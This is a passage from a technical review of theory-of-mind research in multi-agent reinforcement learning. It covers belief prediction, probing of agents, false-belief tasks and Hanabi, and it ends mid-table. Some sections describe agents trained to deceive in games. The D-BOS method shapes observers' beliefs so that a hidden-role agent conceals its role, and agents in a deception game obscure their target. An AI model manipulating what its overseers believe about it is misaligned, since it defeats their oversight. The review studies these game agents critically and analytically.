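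In this larger analysis, marking a destination closed slightly raised its probability, by 0.16 percentage points for familiar agents and 0.10 for new ones. The probability fell, as expected, only in the version with more closed places, by 1.1 points for familiar agents. Given the other figures Doering and colleagues report for that group, the destination's probability must have averaged at least 8.7% before the edit, so the edit removed at most about an eighth of it.

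The researchers also gave the goal head one agent's preferences and path with the b̂ from another trip. This swap barely changed the predicted goals (KL divergence of about 0.002), while setting every belief to "open" changed them more (0.024). If b̂ differed substantially between agents and the goal head relied on those differences, the swap should have had a larger effect. The result is consistent with a belief head that has mostly learned which places agents in general tend to think are closed.

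### Why the belief channel can be removed

Doering and colleagues also trained the network without its belief head and the encoder for recent trips. On the familiar patterns, its goal accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's and was slightly higher at some points along the path. Removing the desire channel made the network perform much worse.

One reason is that the beliefs rarely affect an agent's choice, because they matter only when the agent picks a category in which it believes something is closed. Across the eight patterns, this applies to 10 of the 48 combinations of pattern and category, so if agents chose categories equally often, beliefs would make a difference on about a fifth of trips. Even then, an agent that believes its favourite café is closed walks towards a different one, and the network can infer the destination from the path without inferring the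 belief. A belief head that is often wrong about individual agents can add little.

The network without a belief channel does just as well, so the beliefs can't explain the bottleneck's lead over the control on these patterns. A likelier explanation is that the goal head learns more easily from 24 estimated preferences than from the raw encoder outputs.

Doering and colleagues don't regard the result as a weakness, since they included the belief channel to make interventions possible, not to improve accuracy. The network needs the channel to predict where an agent would go if it thought the café was closed, but the prediction is useful only if the goal head has learned what a closed café implies. Training put little pressure on the network to learn this, because it could predict goals equally well without doing so.

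### Belief prediction as a side task

Earlier work had found that training on beliefs could improve predictions of goals even when the goal prediction had no access to the predicted beliefs. Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, had the observer learn from itself because it can't normally get labels for other agents' beliefs. An agent searches a small maze for a target that it can see only within a 5×5 square, and plans its route using an explicit probability distribution over the target's location. The agent's paths and distributions then serve as training examples for a network that predicts other agents' targets.

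One version of this network predicts the actor's target, next action and next position, and the other also predicts the actor's belief. Each prediction comes from a separate head on top of shared layers, so the target head doesn't receive the belief head's output. Training on beliefs can therefore improve the other predictions only by changing what the shared layers learn.

With very little data, 150 paths from five mazes, the extra task made target prediction worse, at 59.3% against 61.5% without it. The gain peaked at just under 1.9 points with 25 mazes and fell to 0.8 with 300. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, the 2024 account of the same model, attributes the pattern to regularization, in which an extra task makes a network less likely to memorize accidental features of its training data, an effect that matters less when there is plenty of data.

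However, the gain was much larger where beliefs should matter. When the actor couldn't yet see its target, belief training raised accuracy from 51.1% to 58.2% with 15 mazes. When decoy objects lay on the actor's route to the target, Bianco and Ognibene found gains of up to 12.8 points. General regularization doesn't obviously explain why the gains were larger in these cases. To predict an actor's belief, the shared layers have to record which places the actor has searched and ruled out, and the target head can use the same record. A network can thus learn something relevant to belief from belief labels without any of its other predictions depending on a belief.

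### Learning beliefs about beliefs

Acting agents raise the further question of whether representing a partner's belief improves their own decisions. Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to form nested beliefs and gave their policies access to the result. For an agent i with one partner j, training works as follows:

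1. During a game, a recurrent network compresses everything i has observed into a code, b̂ᵢ.
2. After the game, i receives the true state S and learns a first-order belief by minimizing −log p(S | b̂ᵢ).
3. It also receives j's observations and runs them through its own recurrent network. This gives the belief that i would have held in j's place.
4. From that belief, i draws K samples of the state.
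5. It learns a nested belief by minimizing −log p(s₁, …, s_K | b̂ᵢ), which means predicting the whole set of samples from its own observations alone.

During play, i no longer receives the state or j's observations. Repeating steps 3 to 5 adds further levels, such as beliefs about what j thinks i believes. Moreno and colleagues count these levels from zero, so their "first-order" belief is a nested belief in the sense used here.

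The labels for the nested belief come from agent i's network, not from agent j. If j interprets evidence differently from i, the labels are wrong, and the loss does not correct them.

A version of the tiger game shows why K has to be greater than one. The tiger has a 50% chance of growling in each round, and when it does, player 1 can hear exactly which door the tiger is behind. Player 2 listens from farther away and can hear whether there was a growl but not where it came from. Player 2 scores one point each time it correctly guesses whether player 1 will open a door or keep listening.

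Suppose player 2 learns from a single sample of player 1's belief. After a growl the sample is "left" half the time, because the tiger is on the left half the time. After silence it is also "left" half the time, because player 1 doesn't know where the tiger is. With ten samples, player 2 can infer how sure player 1 is from their spread. After a growl all ten agree, since player 1 is certain, while after silence they all agree only once in about 500 rounds.

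Moreno and colleagues trained player 2 with a policy that received only samples from its nested belief. Player 2 learned to play the game with K = 10 but not with K = 1. A third player, which had to predict whether player 2 would commit to a guess, also succeeded only with K = 10.

Here the content of the nested belief clearly affects decisions, because the policy has no other source of information. Without that restriction, player 2 could solve the game by following the rule "predict an open door after a growl", without representing anyone's belief. Player 1 is also either certain and right or completely unsure, so player 2 never has to recognise a false belief.

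The main experiment used a more complex game, Running with Scissors. Two players collect rocks, papers and scissors in a 15×23 grid, each seeing only a small area around itself. Their inventories decide the outcome as in rock-paper-scissors. A player does best by working out what its opponent is collecting and gathering the item that beats it. Agents learned to predict the state S, which consisted of the players' private inventories.

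Moreno and colleagues compared agents that had first-order or nested beliefs with two baselines. One had the same architecture, but its recurrent networks learned only from the game's rewards. The other learned to predict its opponent's actions and observations. Moreno and colleagues trained each type among six other agents, three of which had an extra reward for collecting one particular item. Both kinds of belief agent earned clearly more than both baselines over six runs, though the paper shows the returns only as curves, without exact values.

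The belief agents have an advantage in this comparison because their labels give the opponent's inventory, the hidden fact that matters most for winning. The agent that predicts actions and observations has to learn by itself that the inventory matters. Its poor results show that well-chosen labels help, but this advantage has little to do with theory of mind, since an agent can estimate what another is carrying without representing that agent's beliefs.

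The comparison between first-order and nested beliefs is more informative. When three agents of each kind trained together, the ones with nested beliefs earned more over eight runs. With K = 1 instead of 10, they did slightly worse than the first-order agents. The K = 1 agents also had an extra prediction task, so the task alone did not produce the advantage, which depended on labels that show how certain the opponent is.

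Even so, the policy in Running with Scissors takes the code b̂ᵢ as input rather than the decoded nested belief. Only the belief losses train b̂ᵢ. The policy also takes in a second code, which only the rewards train. The policy can use anything in b̂ᵢ that helped to predict the samples, such as whether the opponent has been near a certain pile of items, without using the belief inferred from that information.

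### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) use nested beliefs as a source of reward. Each agent's policy contains a belief layer b, trained on the true facts about the environment, and a residual z for whatever else the policy needs. The policy could ignore b if z also contained the beliefs, so they penalize the mutual information between b and z, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. Rewards don't train the belief layer, so an agent can't gain by reporting false beliefs.

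The agent also predicts the belief layer of every other agent. The accuracy of these predictions becomes part of its reward:

r = r_task + λ r_ToM

r_ToM = −(1/K) Σᵢ error(Bᵢ, b⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here K is the number of agents, Bᵢ is the prediction of agent i's belief, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is that agent's actual belief layer, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. Because the bonus is a reward and not just a loss on the predictions, the agent can also increase it through actions that make other agents' beliefs easier to predict, such as keeping those agents in view.

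The task is a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two green agents are rewarded when one of them is close to the target and the red adversary is far from it. They can identify the target from a distance signal that the adversary doesn't receive, so the adversary has to infer it from their movements. Oguntola and colleagues trained agents without beliefs, agents with first-order beliefs only, and two versions in which one side also had the bonus for predicting beliefs. The table gives mean rewards over five random seeds.

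| Training | Green agents | Red adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| First-order beliefs for all | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| Plus bonus for the green agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| Plus bonus for the adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the bonus did better, and the other side did worse. The green agents each drifted towards their own landmark without the bonus, but with it they sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode, which could make it harder to tell which landmark was the target. An adversary with the bonus moved to a landmark more decisively.

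These results come from a single simple game, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. They report only rewards and observed strategies, which don't show how accurately the agents predicted one another's beliefs. The bonus may also have worked by changing how the agents behaved during training. Rewarding an adversary for predicting the green agents' beliefs gives it a reason to watch them, which is how it can find the target in this game. A bonus for predicting the green agents' next moves would give it the same reason. Without a comparison of the two bonuses, the experiment supports rewarding attention to other agents but doesn't show that their beliefs are the right thing to predict.

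### Shaping what observers believe

In some games an agent gains by changing what others believe about it. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, studied games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players without being identified. Their method, D-BOS, keeps an estimate of the probability that each observer gives to the agent's possible roles. After every action a, Bayes' rule updates the estimate:

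b′(z) = π(a | o, z) b(z) / Σ_z′ π(a | o, z′) b(z′)

Here z is a possible role, and π(a | o, z) is the probability that an agent with that role would take action a after observation o. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is a spy. The player then does something that spies do 20% of the time and loyal players do 60% of the time. The observer's estimate should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, and a second such action should reduce it to 10%.

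The formula also shows how a small change in the agent's policy would change an observer's belief several steps later. D-BOS trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the agent's observation and the observers' estimated beliefs. It then adjusts the policy so that the observers' beliefs after k steps are ones for which the critic estimates high future reward. The only reward is the game's own, so the agent can learn to hide its role or reveal it, whichever earns more reward.

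Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which gives agents a bonus for actions that conceal their role. They tested the methods on Avalon, Rescue-the-General and a coin-collecting game. In Rescue-the-General, a red player tries to kill a general before the blue team rescues him. The first two columns give win rates and the last gives returns, all with standard errors.

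| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General | Coin game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.960 ± 0.147 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.307 ± 0.285 |
| D-BOS, k = 1 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.000 ± 0.251 |
| D-BOS, k = 3 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.013 ± 0.195 |
| D-BOS, k = 5 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.227 ± 0.848 |
| D-BOS with separate observers, k = 1 | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
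| D-BOS with separate observers, k = 3 | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

Most of the improvements over PPO are small compared with their uncertainty. In Rescue-the-General, for example, the gain of 0.104 at k = 3 is less than the standard error of that result. Looking further ahead can also make performance worse, and in the same game it collapsed at k = 5. Sane and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated belief can grow in proportion to k, and they attribute the collapse to such errors.

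The clear exception is the version of D-BOS with separate observers in Avalon. The basic version uses the agent's own observation in place of every observer's view of it, so it estimates the same belief for all observers. The version with separate observers learns to predict what each observer thinks the agent can see, so it can track a different belief for each. Its win rate of 0.557 is 0.214 above PPO's, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. One would expect this if it helps to distinguish allies' beliefs from enemies'. But this version also has an extra trained module, and the experiment doesn't separate the module's effect from that of more accurate beliefs.

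D-BOS can't show that a network has learned to represent beliefs, because Sane and colleagues built the belief update into the method. Its estimates are what a Bayesian observer would conclude, and the researchers point out that real observers need not reason this way. They tested the agents only against opponents that had trained alongside them, so the learned strategies may not work against other opponents.

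### What a gain in performance can show

Training an agent to predict a partner's beliefs can improve its score even if its decisions don't depend on those predictions. The training tends to make the agent store the cues its partner has seen, and its policy may use those cues directly. Deleting the predicted belief would then not change the agent's decisions.

Comparing agents with and without belief training can't show whether belief labels have special value. A better comparison would include an agent trained to predict the cues themselves, which contain the same information before it is combined into a belief. If that agent improved just as much, belief labels would have no special value. Another agent could train on belief labels from unrelated episodes. Because those labels contain no information about the current partner, any improvement in its play would have to come from a general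 effect of having a second task.

These comparisons concern what an agent learns. To test whether a trained agent uses its predicted beliefs, researchers can give its policy a belief predicted in a different episode, as Doering and colleagues did with their goal head. If the policy also receives other information, as in Running with Scissors, it may play just as well after the swap. In D-BOS the beliefs affect the policy only through training, so researchers would instead have to exchange the estimated beliefs of allies and enemies while the agent is still learning. If the agent kept its advantage in Avalon after this exchange, the advantage would not depend on knowing which players hold which beliefs.

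## What probes find in agents trained to act alongside others

An agent trained only for reward gets no labels for its partner's beliefs, but it might still learn to track them if doing so increased its reward. Researchers have probed agents for what a partner can see, where it is heading and how skilled it is. Most of these agents learned from reward alone, though the ones probed for a partner's skill also learned to predict what would happen next.

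### Whether a competitor can see the food

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) simulated the chimpanzee food competition in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Aru and Vicente favour this task over the Sally-Anne test because it doesn't depend on language and gives an artificial agent the clear goal of getting food.

The learning agent plays the subordinate. It starts at the left edge of a small grid, and the food and the dominant appear at random within a 5×5 area. The agent earns 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can see. The penalty stands in for the punishment a real chimpanzee would risk. The agent also loses 0.1 points with every step. The dominant doesn't learn or move, so the agent never has to predict what it will do.

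Each agent sees everything within a 180-degree field of view, and the grid has no barriers. The dominant therefore sees the food if the food is ahead of it and not behind it. If f and d are the positions of the food and the dominant, and u is an arrow pointing the way the dominant faces, the condition is roughly

u · (f − d) > 0

The agent has to combine three facts to work this out: where the food is, where the dominant is and which way the dominant faces. It may lose sight of the food or the dominant as it turns, so its network includes an LSTM.

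Labash and colleagues wanted to know which form of input makes the task easiest to learn. Allocentric vision shows the grid as a fixed camera above it would, with directions given as north, south, east and west. Egocentric vision shows everything relative to the agent, so the scene rotates when the agent turns. Actions can also be allocentric ("move north") or egocentric ("move forward"). The researchers trained four versions of the agent, one for each combination of vision and action, for 20 million steps each.

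In a preliminary test, the researchers trained the network, without its memory, only to judge whether the dominant could see the food at the start of an episode. The network passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training with allocentric vision, but reached only about 83% after twenty with egocentric vision. But when agents learned from reward, only the one with both egocentric vision and egocentric actions did well, taking the food in 93.38% of the episodes where this was safe and leaving it in 99.3% of those where it wasn't. That agent can use simple rules, such as moving forward when food is ahead, while the others must also account for their own orientation.

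The fully allocentric agent avoided watched food in 95.89% of episodes, but an agent that never ate anything would score 100% on this measure. Its success rate with safe food is more informative and was clearly lower. Labash and colleagues report it as 78.49% in one sentence and 32.59% in another, and one of these figures presumably belongs to a different version.

They then fitted linear probes to every layer of the four reward-trained agents to decode whether the food was in the dominant's field of view. The probes did so reliably for three of the four agents. Accuracy rose from the raw input to a peak around the last convolutional layer and the LSTM, then fell slightly towards the output.

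Only one of the four agents played well, so at least two of the three with decodable information about what the dominant could see did not. For those two, a lack of that information was apparently not the main difficulty.

In this game, the dominant can see the food in exactly those episodes where eating it carries a 1,000-point penalty, so a probe for "the dominant sees the food" would train on the same labels as a probe for "this food is bad to eat". The network may store only the food's value, which it has learned to calculate from the three facts. To separate the two variables, researchers could add food that is bad for another reason, such as its colour, or a second dominant that never punishes anyone. A network that represents the dominant's view should still encode that a harmless dominant can see the food.

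Psychologists call the ability to judge what someone else can see "level 1" perspective taking, and the ability to judge how it looks to them "level 2". Labash and colleagues are cautious about what their agents learned, and propose "level 0" for agents that show level-1 behaviour only after extensive training on the same task. Hare's chimpanzees had no such training and also had to deal with barriers.

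### Where partners are heading

In cooperative navigation the partners move and learn, so an agent has a reason to anticipate them. Matiisen and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, studied three agents that have to cover three landmarks on a flat surface without deciding beforehand who goes where. They all receive the same reward at each step:

r = −Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ − c

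Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from agent j to landmark i, and c is the number of collisions. The reward is highest when every landmark has an agent on it and no agents collide.

Each agent observes 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Its network has two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory, so it chooses each action from a single observation. The training method, MADDPG, also gives each agent a critic with access to all agents' observations and actions. The critic is used only during training, and the agents are never explicitly trained to predict where their partners will go.

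The researchers define an intention as a plan to cover a particular landmark. They ran the trained agents for 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and fitted a separate linear probe at each step to predict which landmark a partner would cover at the end of the episode. This label records what the partner eventually did, so it measures the partner's intention at each step only indirectly.

The first results were misleadingly good because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly without using the activations. If each agent always goes to its own landmark, the agents can also coordinate without watching or anticipating one another.

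Matiisen and colleagues therefore trained new agents whose order changed at random in every episode. The order determines where each partner's position appears in an agent's observation, so an agent could no longer assume that the partner in a given slot would always behave the same way. With these agents, probes on the first hidden layer identified a partner's final landmark 55–80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their accuracy was above chance at the first step and rose during the episode. Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate. Probes on the inputs or the actions were only slightly above chance, which the researchers attribute to leftover preferences.

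However, a probe could beat random guessing among the three landmarks without any information about the agent's partners. If an agent is heading to landmark A and its partners to B and C, a probe that reads only the agent's own destination could rule out A and guess a partner's destination correctly half the time. The agent's own destination was in fact easier to decode than its partners'. The lowest accuracy, 55%, is therefore not much better than this shortcut could achieve, although the shortcut would work less well when several agents went to the same landmark.

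Accuracy of 80% is much harder to explain this way. But late in an episode a partner is often at or near its landmark, so the probe may only be reading the partner's position. The researchers suggest that the agents could beat chance at the first step by assuming that everyone goes to the nearest landmark. A better comparison would be a decoder given the agent's own destination and each partner's nearest landmark. If the probe of the hidden layer predicted better than that decoder, the layer would contain information about where partners were going beyond what their positions suggest.

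Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the inputs and actions but not with an untrained network, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement over the raw inputs comes from training. Finding a partner's nearest landmark involves comparing distances, which a linear probe can't calculate from coordinates. Even with random weights, a hidden layer combines coordinates in non-linear ways, and this alone could make distances easier to decode.

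Accuracy never reached 100%, even at the end. The researchers think this is because the agents don't need all the information the probe tries to decode. An agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free. If it is heading for A, it should act the same way no matter which partner goes to B and which goes to C. Pynadath and Marsella's bully could merge models of the teacher for the same reason. The drop in accuracy from the first hidden layer to the second fits this explanation, since the layer nearer the output presumably keeps mainly what the agent needs to choose its action.

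### Partners that always go to the same landmark

Matiisen and colleagues tested whether agents could adapt to unfamiliar partners by placing each trained agent with two "Sheldons", simple agents that go straight to a fixed landmark and stay there. This left one landmark for the trained agent. The researchers tried every combination of agent and free landmark in five training runs, which gave 45 results for each training method. They also tested two other remedies for fixed preferences. One had all three agents share one network, and the other trained an ensemble of different agents for each position so that every agent met a wider range of partners.

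The table shows how often the agents covered all three landmarks, with standard deviations.

| Training method | With training partners | With fixed-target partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% ± 9.8 | 31.0% ± 29.9 |
| Shared network | 32.8% ± 7.7 | 38.0% ± 5.3 |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% ± 7.6 | 40.4% ± 5.5 |
| Ensemble | 60.8% ± 4.8 | 29.5% ± 32.4 |

The standard agents lost nearly half of their success rate. The standard deviation was large because they preferred some landmarks to others. They did very well when their favourite landmark was free, because fixed-target partners are so reliable, and very badly when only their least favourite was left. Ensembles had the same problem. Shuffling almost closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, but partly because the shuffled agents did worse with familiar ones. With fixed-target partners, the shuffled agents outperformed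 the standard agents by a modest margin that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

These figures also roughly indicate whether the agents took their partners into account. If an agent ignored its partners, how often it chose each landmark would not depend on which one was free. If it covered one landmark per episode, its success rates for the three possible free landmarks would add up to at most 100%, so their average could not exceed 33.3%. The standard agents and the ensembles scored below this limit, so the results give no reason to think they responded to their partners, though they may have done so and then failed to reach the right landmark. The shuffled agents scored seven points above the limit, so their choice of landmark must have depended to some extent on what their partners did.

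The shuffled agents are also the ones in which the probes found information about partners' destinations, but they may not have used it. They could have done equally well by heading for a landmark, finding it occupied and moving on. They also collided far more often with fixed-target partners than with each other, averaging 4.9 collisions compared with 0.5. Some of this increase is expected because fixed-target partners don't get out of the way. Still, an agent that anticipated where its partners were going should have been able to avoid many of the collisions, since these partners move so predictably.

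### How skilled a partner is

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) decoded a more lasting characteristic of the partner. Their agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soups for a shared reward. The researchers aim to train an agent that can cooperate with new partners in new kitchens.

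The researchers first train a group of partners, each of which learns by playing with copies of itself in many randomly generated kitchens. They save each partner at an early, middle and late point in its training, so that the partners vary in skill. A new agent, the cooperator, then learns to play with this group. In tests with 73 people, the cooperator scored higher than agents trained by five other methods, and participants rated it the most adaptable.

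The cooperator doesn't learn from reward alone. An LSTM compresses its history into a list of numbers, z, from which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts the next state of the game. The training objective is

J = expected reward − λ L_pred

L_pred = −log p(s′ | z, a)

where a is the cooperator's own action, s′ is the next state and λ is a weight. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the second term pushes z towards information that helps to predict the partner. Prediction made a practical difference, since cooperators trained without it performed clearly worse with unfamiliar partners.

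Zhang and colleagues ran 20 episodes with each partner and, at every step, fitted a linear classifier to predict the partner's training stage (early, middle or late) from z. In the example they present, accuracy was consistently above chance and improved during the episode, as expected if the cooperator was gathering evidence about its partner.

The state of the kitchen is a possible confound, because skilled partners get more done, so a network that only tracked pots and soups would contain clues about their skill. As a control, the researchers tried to decode partner skill from an agent that had trained across many kitchens but only with copies of itself. They found no comparable result, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since that agent also has to track the kitchen. But the control agent had neither varied partners nor the prediction task, so the comparison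 doesn't show which of the two made partner skill decodable.

The classifier may also have learned to recognise particular partners, since there were only a few and Zhang and colleagues don't describe testing it on partners outside its training data. Their results with people are useful here because the classifier had not been trained on human play. When they applied it to the cooperator's activations during games with people, the people it classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the researchers describe the relationship as loose.

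They also tested whether the cooperator acts differently with partners of different skill. They recorded 8,000 episodes with partners from each stage and selected game states that the cooperator had reached more than ten times with every stage, leaving out the first ten steps of each episode. For each state s, they measured how much the cooperator's action A depended on the partner's stage Z:

I(A; Z | s) = ⅓ Σ_z KL(π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s))

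Here π(a | s, z) gives the frequencies of the cooperator's actions with partners at stage z, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. The measure is zero if the cooperator behaves the same way with partners at all three stages. Suppose it chooses the nearer of two pots 80% of the time with late-stage partners, 50% with middle-stage partners and 20% with early-stage partners, and otherwise goes to the other pot. The measure is then about 0.19 bits.

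Any finite set of episodes would show some dependence by chance, so Zhang and colleagues shuffled the stage labels 1,000 times and recalculated the measure. The real value was significantly higher than the shuffled values for all eight cooperators in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). In an example from one kitchen, the upper pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the cooperator tends to use the closer right-hand pot, apparently leaving its partner to add the last onion to the upper pot. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

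The comparison holds the current state of the game fixed, so the difference must come from what the cooperator remembers about the episode. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than a difference in overall behaviour would be, but it doesn't show that the decoded skill level causes the difference. The cooperator might remember only that its partner had recently walked past an onion, or where the partner had been standing. Zhang and colleagues didn't edit z to see whether the cooperator's actions would change, and they acknowledge that z captures broad skill more than what a specific partner is about to do.

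### View, destination and skill are not mistaken beliefs

Each of these studies decodes something the agent has to infer about its partner, but none decodes the partner's beliefs.

| Study | Training signal | Decoded variable | Can the partner have a false belief about the scene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labash and colleagues | Reward | Whether the dominant can see the food | No, the food never moves and the dominant has no memory |
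| Matiisen and colleagues | Reward | The landmark a partner ends up covering | No, everyone sees all the positions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward and predicting the next state | The partner's training stage | No, both cooks see the whole kitchen |

Field of view comes closest to belief. But if the food moved while the dominant was looking away, the agent couldn't infer the dominant's belief from its current line of sight alone and would have to remember what the dominant had seen earlier.

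Where an agent is going is easy to confuse with what it believes. If researchers probed an agent watching Sally for where she would go next, they would decode the basket, which is also where she thinks her marble is. Experiments with navigation partners can't separate the two, because those partners are never wrong about where the landmarks are. An agent's skill is even less closely related to its beliefs. A novice cook may take an onion to the wrong pot because it has learned a poor policy, even though it can see both pots clearly.

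Competitive games add another variable, the opponent's strategy. Ostrow, Yang and Seo used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The network played almost optimally against new algorithmic opponents. Ostrow's related conference abstract, *Neural Representations of Opponent Strategy Support the Adaptive Behavior of Recurrent Actor-Critics* (2022), links this adaptability to representations of the opponent's strategy. A strategy is a rule for choosing, and an observer can learn it from past choices, as in fictitious play, without attributing any belief to the opponent.

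### The search for a partner's false belief

Leaving aside card games and the 2026 corridor experiment, which concerns whether decoded beliefs drive decisions, literature searches found no study that trained agents only for reward and then probed them for a partner's false belief. One may exist, but the closest studies found use other kinds of training.

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) extended the food competition to false beliefs. A player and an opponent watch as a large treat and a small treat go into two of five boxes. The treats may then change places, and a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. Both then choose a box, and if they choose the same one, the opponent gets the treat. The player should therefore take the best treat that the opponent won't go for. The researchers generated 47,040 different trials by varying what happens and what the opponent sees.

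In some trials, a player would lose if it assumed that the large treat is safe whenever its opponent is misinformed. In one, the large treat goes into a box while the wall blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then sees the small treat go into another box, and the two treats swap places while it can't see them. It wrongly believes that there is only a small treat and that this treat is still where it saw it placed, so it will go to the box that now holds the large treat.

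Michelson and colleagues trained a convolutional LSTM on examples labelled with the correct box rather than with reward. It reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial it had trained on. But when it had trained only on trials with a fully informed opponent or no opponent, it did poorly with uninformed and misinformed opponents. The researchers conclude that it tends to learn shallow patterns. They mention probing its activations for beliefs as future work.

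In a follow-up, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda of the same group located the difficulty more precisely. *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* divides the player into separate modules for what each side sees, believes and decides. They began with hand-written rules that solved every trial, then replaced individual modules with neural networks trained only on whether the final choice of box was correct. The module that worked out when the opponent's view was blocked generalized worst. After training on simpler trials, it led to the correct box in only 40–52% of the hardest trials, compared with 20% for random choice. The module that turned the opponent's observations into a belief did better. After training with opponents that hadn't seen a treat being placed, it also worked for opponents with false beliefs.

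In the modular player, hand-written rules determine what each learned module's input and output mean, so the researchers already know where a belief is stored. An ordinary reward-trained network has no such structure. The follow-up also found that using the same modules for the player and its opponent did not reliably improve generalization, which suggests that sharing weights is not enough to make an agent good at taking another's view. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025 abstract) mentions extracting features from different architectures but does not name an opponent's belief as one of those features.

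*ToM2Vec* (2026) adapts the Sally-Anne test to Overcooked. One player leaves a kitchen with eight cupboards along the edge and can no longer see what happens there. The other player must recognise that its absent partner's belief differs from the actual state of the kitchen. The method does well in such tests, but it is designed to teach agents a model of their partners, so its success can't show what an agent would learn from reward alone.

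Researchers could fill this gap with Standoff, which also supports reinforcement learning. They could train a player for reward, add episodes in which the large treat moves twice, and probe the player for where the opponent thinks the treat is. But the opponent in the modular study follows the last-seen rule for the large treat, so the new opponent would also have to learn about treats in other ways, such as by finding a box empty.

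The game's reward also makes false beliefs harder to decode, because the player does not need to know exactly what the opponent believes. Suppose the large treat is in box C, but the opponent missed a move and believes it is in A. The opponent will leave C alone, so the player should go there. The same is true if the opponent believes the treat is in B. The player needs to know only whether the opponent will go for the box with the large treat, much as a navigating agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free. If a probe could not tell whether the opponent believed the treat was in A or in B, the likely reason would be that the distinction did not increase the player's reward. Researchers could make the distinction useful by changing the rules, for example by giving the player a bonus for locking the box that the opponent is about to open.

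## Inferring what a partner knows in Hanabi and Yōkai

In Standoff, a player only has to know whether its opponent will go for a particular box. A partner's exact knowledge matters more in cooperative card games, because players use scarce hints to change it. Researchers have used two such games, Hanabi and Yōkai, to study how agents reason about one another's knowledge.

### A three-card game of Hanabi

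Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team scores a point for each card it plays in ascending order within a colour, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, and three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

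Hanabi's rules require hints to be true, so cards pointed out as green are green. A partner can also learn from the player's choice of hint. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. This works only between players who share the convention.

A three-card version of the game shows what players can infer about each other's beliefs. The cards are two 1s and one 2. Alice and Bob hold one card each, and the third stays in the deck. Alice sees that Bob holds a 1, so her own card is equally likely to be the other 1 or the 2. If she holds the 1, Bob sees it and is 50% sure that his own card is a 1. If she holds the 2, he is 100% sure.

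Alice's nested belief therefore puts probability 0.5 on Bob being 50% sure that his card is a 1, and 0.5 on him being 100% sure. The mean is 75%, but Bob is never 75% sure. If he plays the card without a hint whenever he is at least 70% sure, Alice should expect him to play it half the time. If she knew only the mean, she would expect him to play it every time and would never give him a hint.

Someone who saw neither hand would think Bob has a two in three chance of holding a 1. This is the public belief, the probability distribution over hidden facts given the players' common knowledge.

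### Acting on the public belief

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a Hanabi agent, BAD, around the public belief. All players see every hint, play and discard, so each of them can calculate the same distribution:

B = P(hidden cards | all public events so far)

This is the first-order belief an onlooker would hold after following the game without seeing any hands, not any particular player's belief.

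An agent that acted on B alone would ignore the cards it can see. BAD therefore uses B to choose a rule, which gives the acting player an action for every set of cards that player might be looking at. All players know the rule because they run the same network with the same random seed. The acting player applies it to the cards in view. The others then see the action and rule out every deal in which the rule would have produced a different one:

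B′(f) ∝ B(f) × 1[rule(f) = action]

Here f is what the acting player might be seeing, and the last term is 1 if the rule gives the observed action and 0 otherwise. In the three-card game, the rule might tell Bob to play if he sees a 2 and otherwise to give a hint:

| Alice's card | Bob's card | Public belief | Bob's belief that he holds a 1 | Bob's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 50% | Hint |
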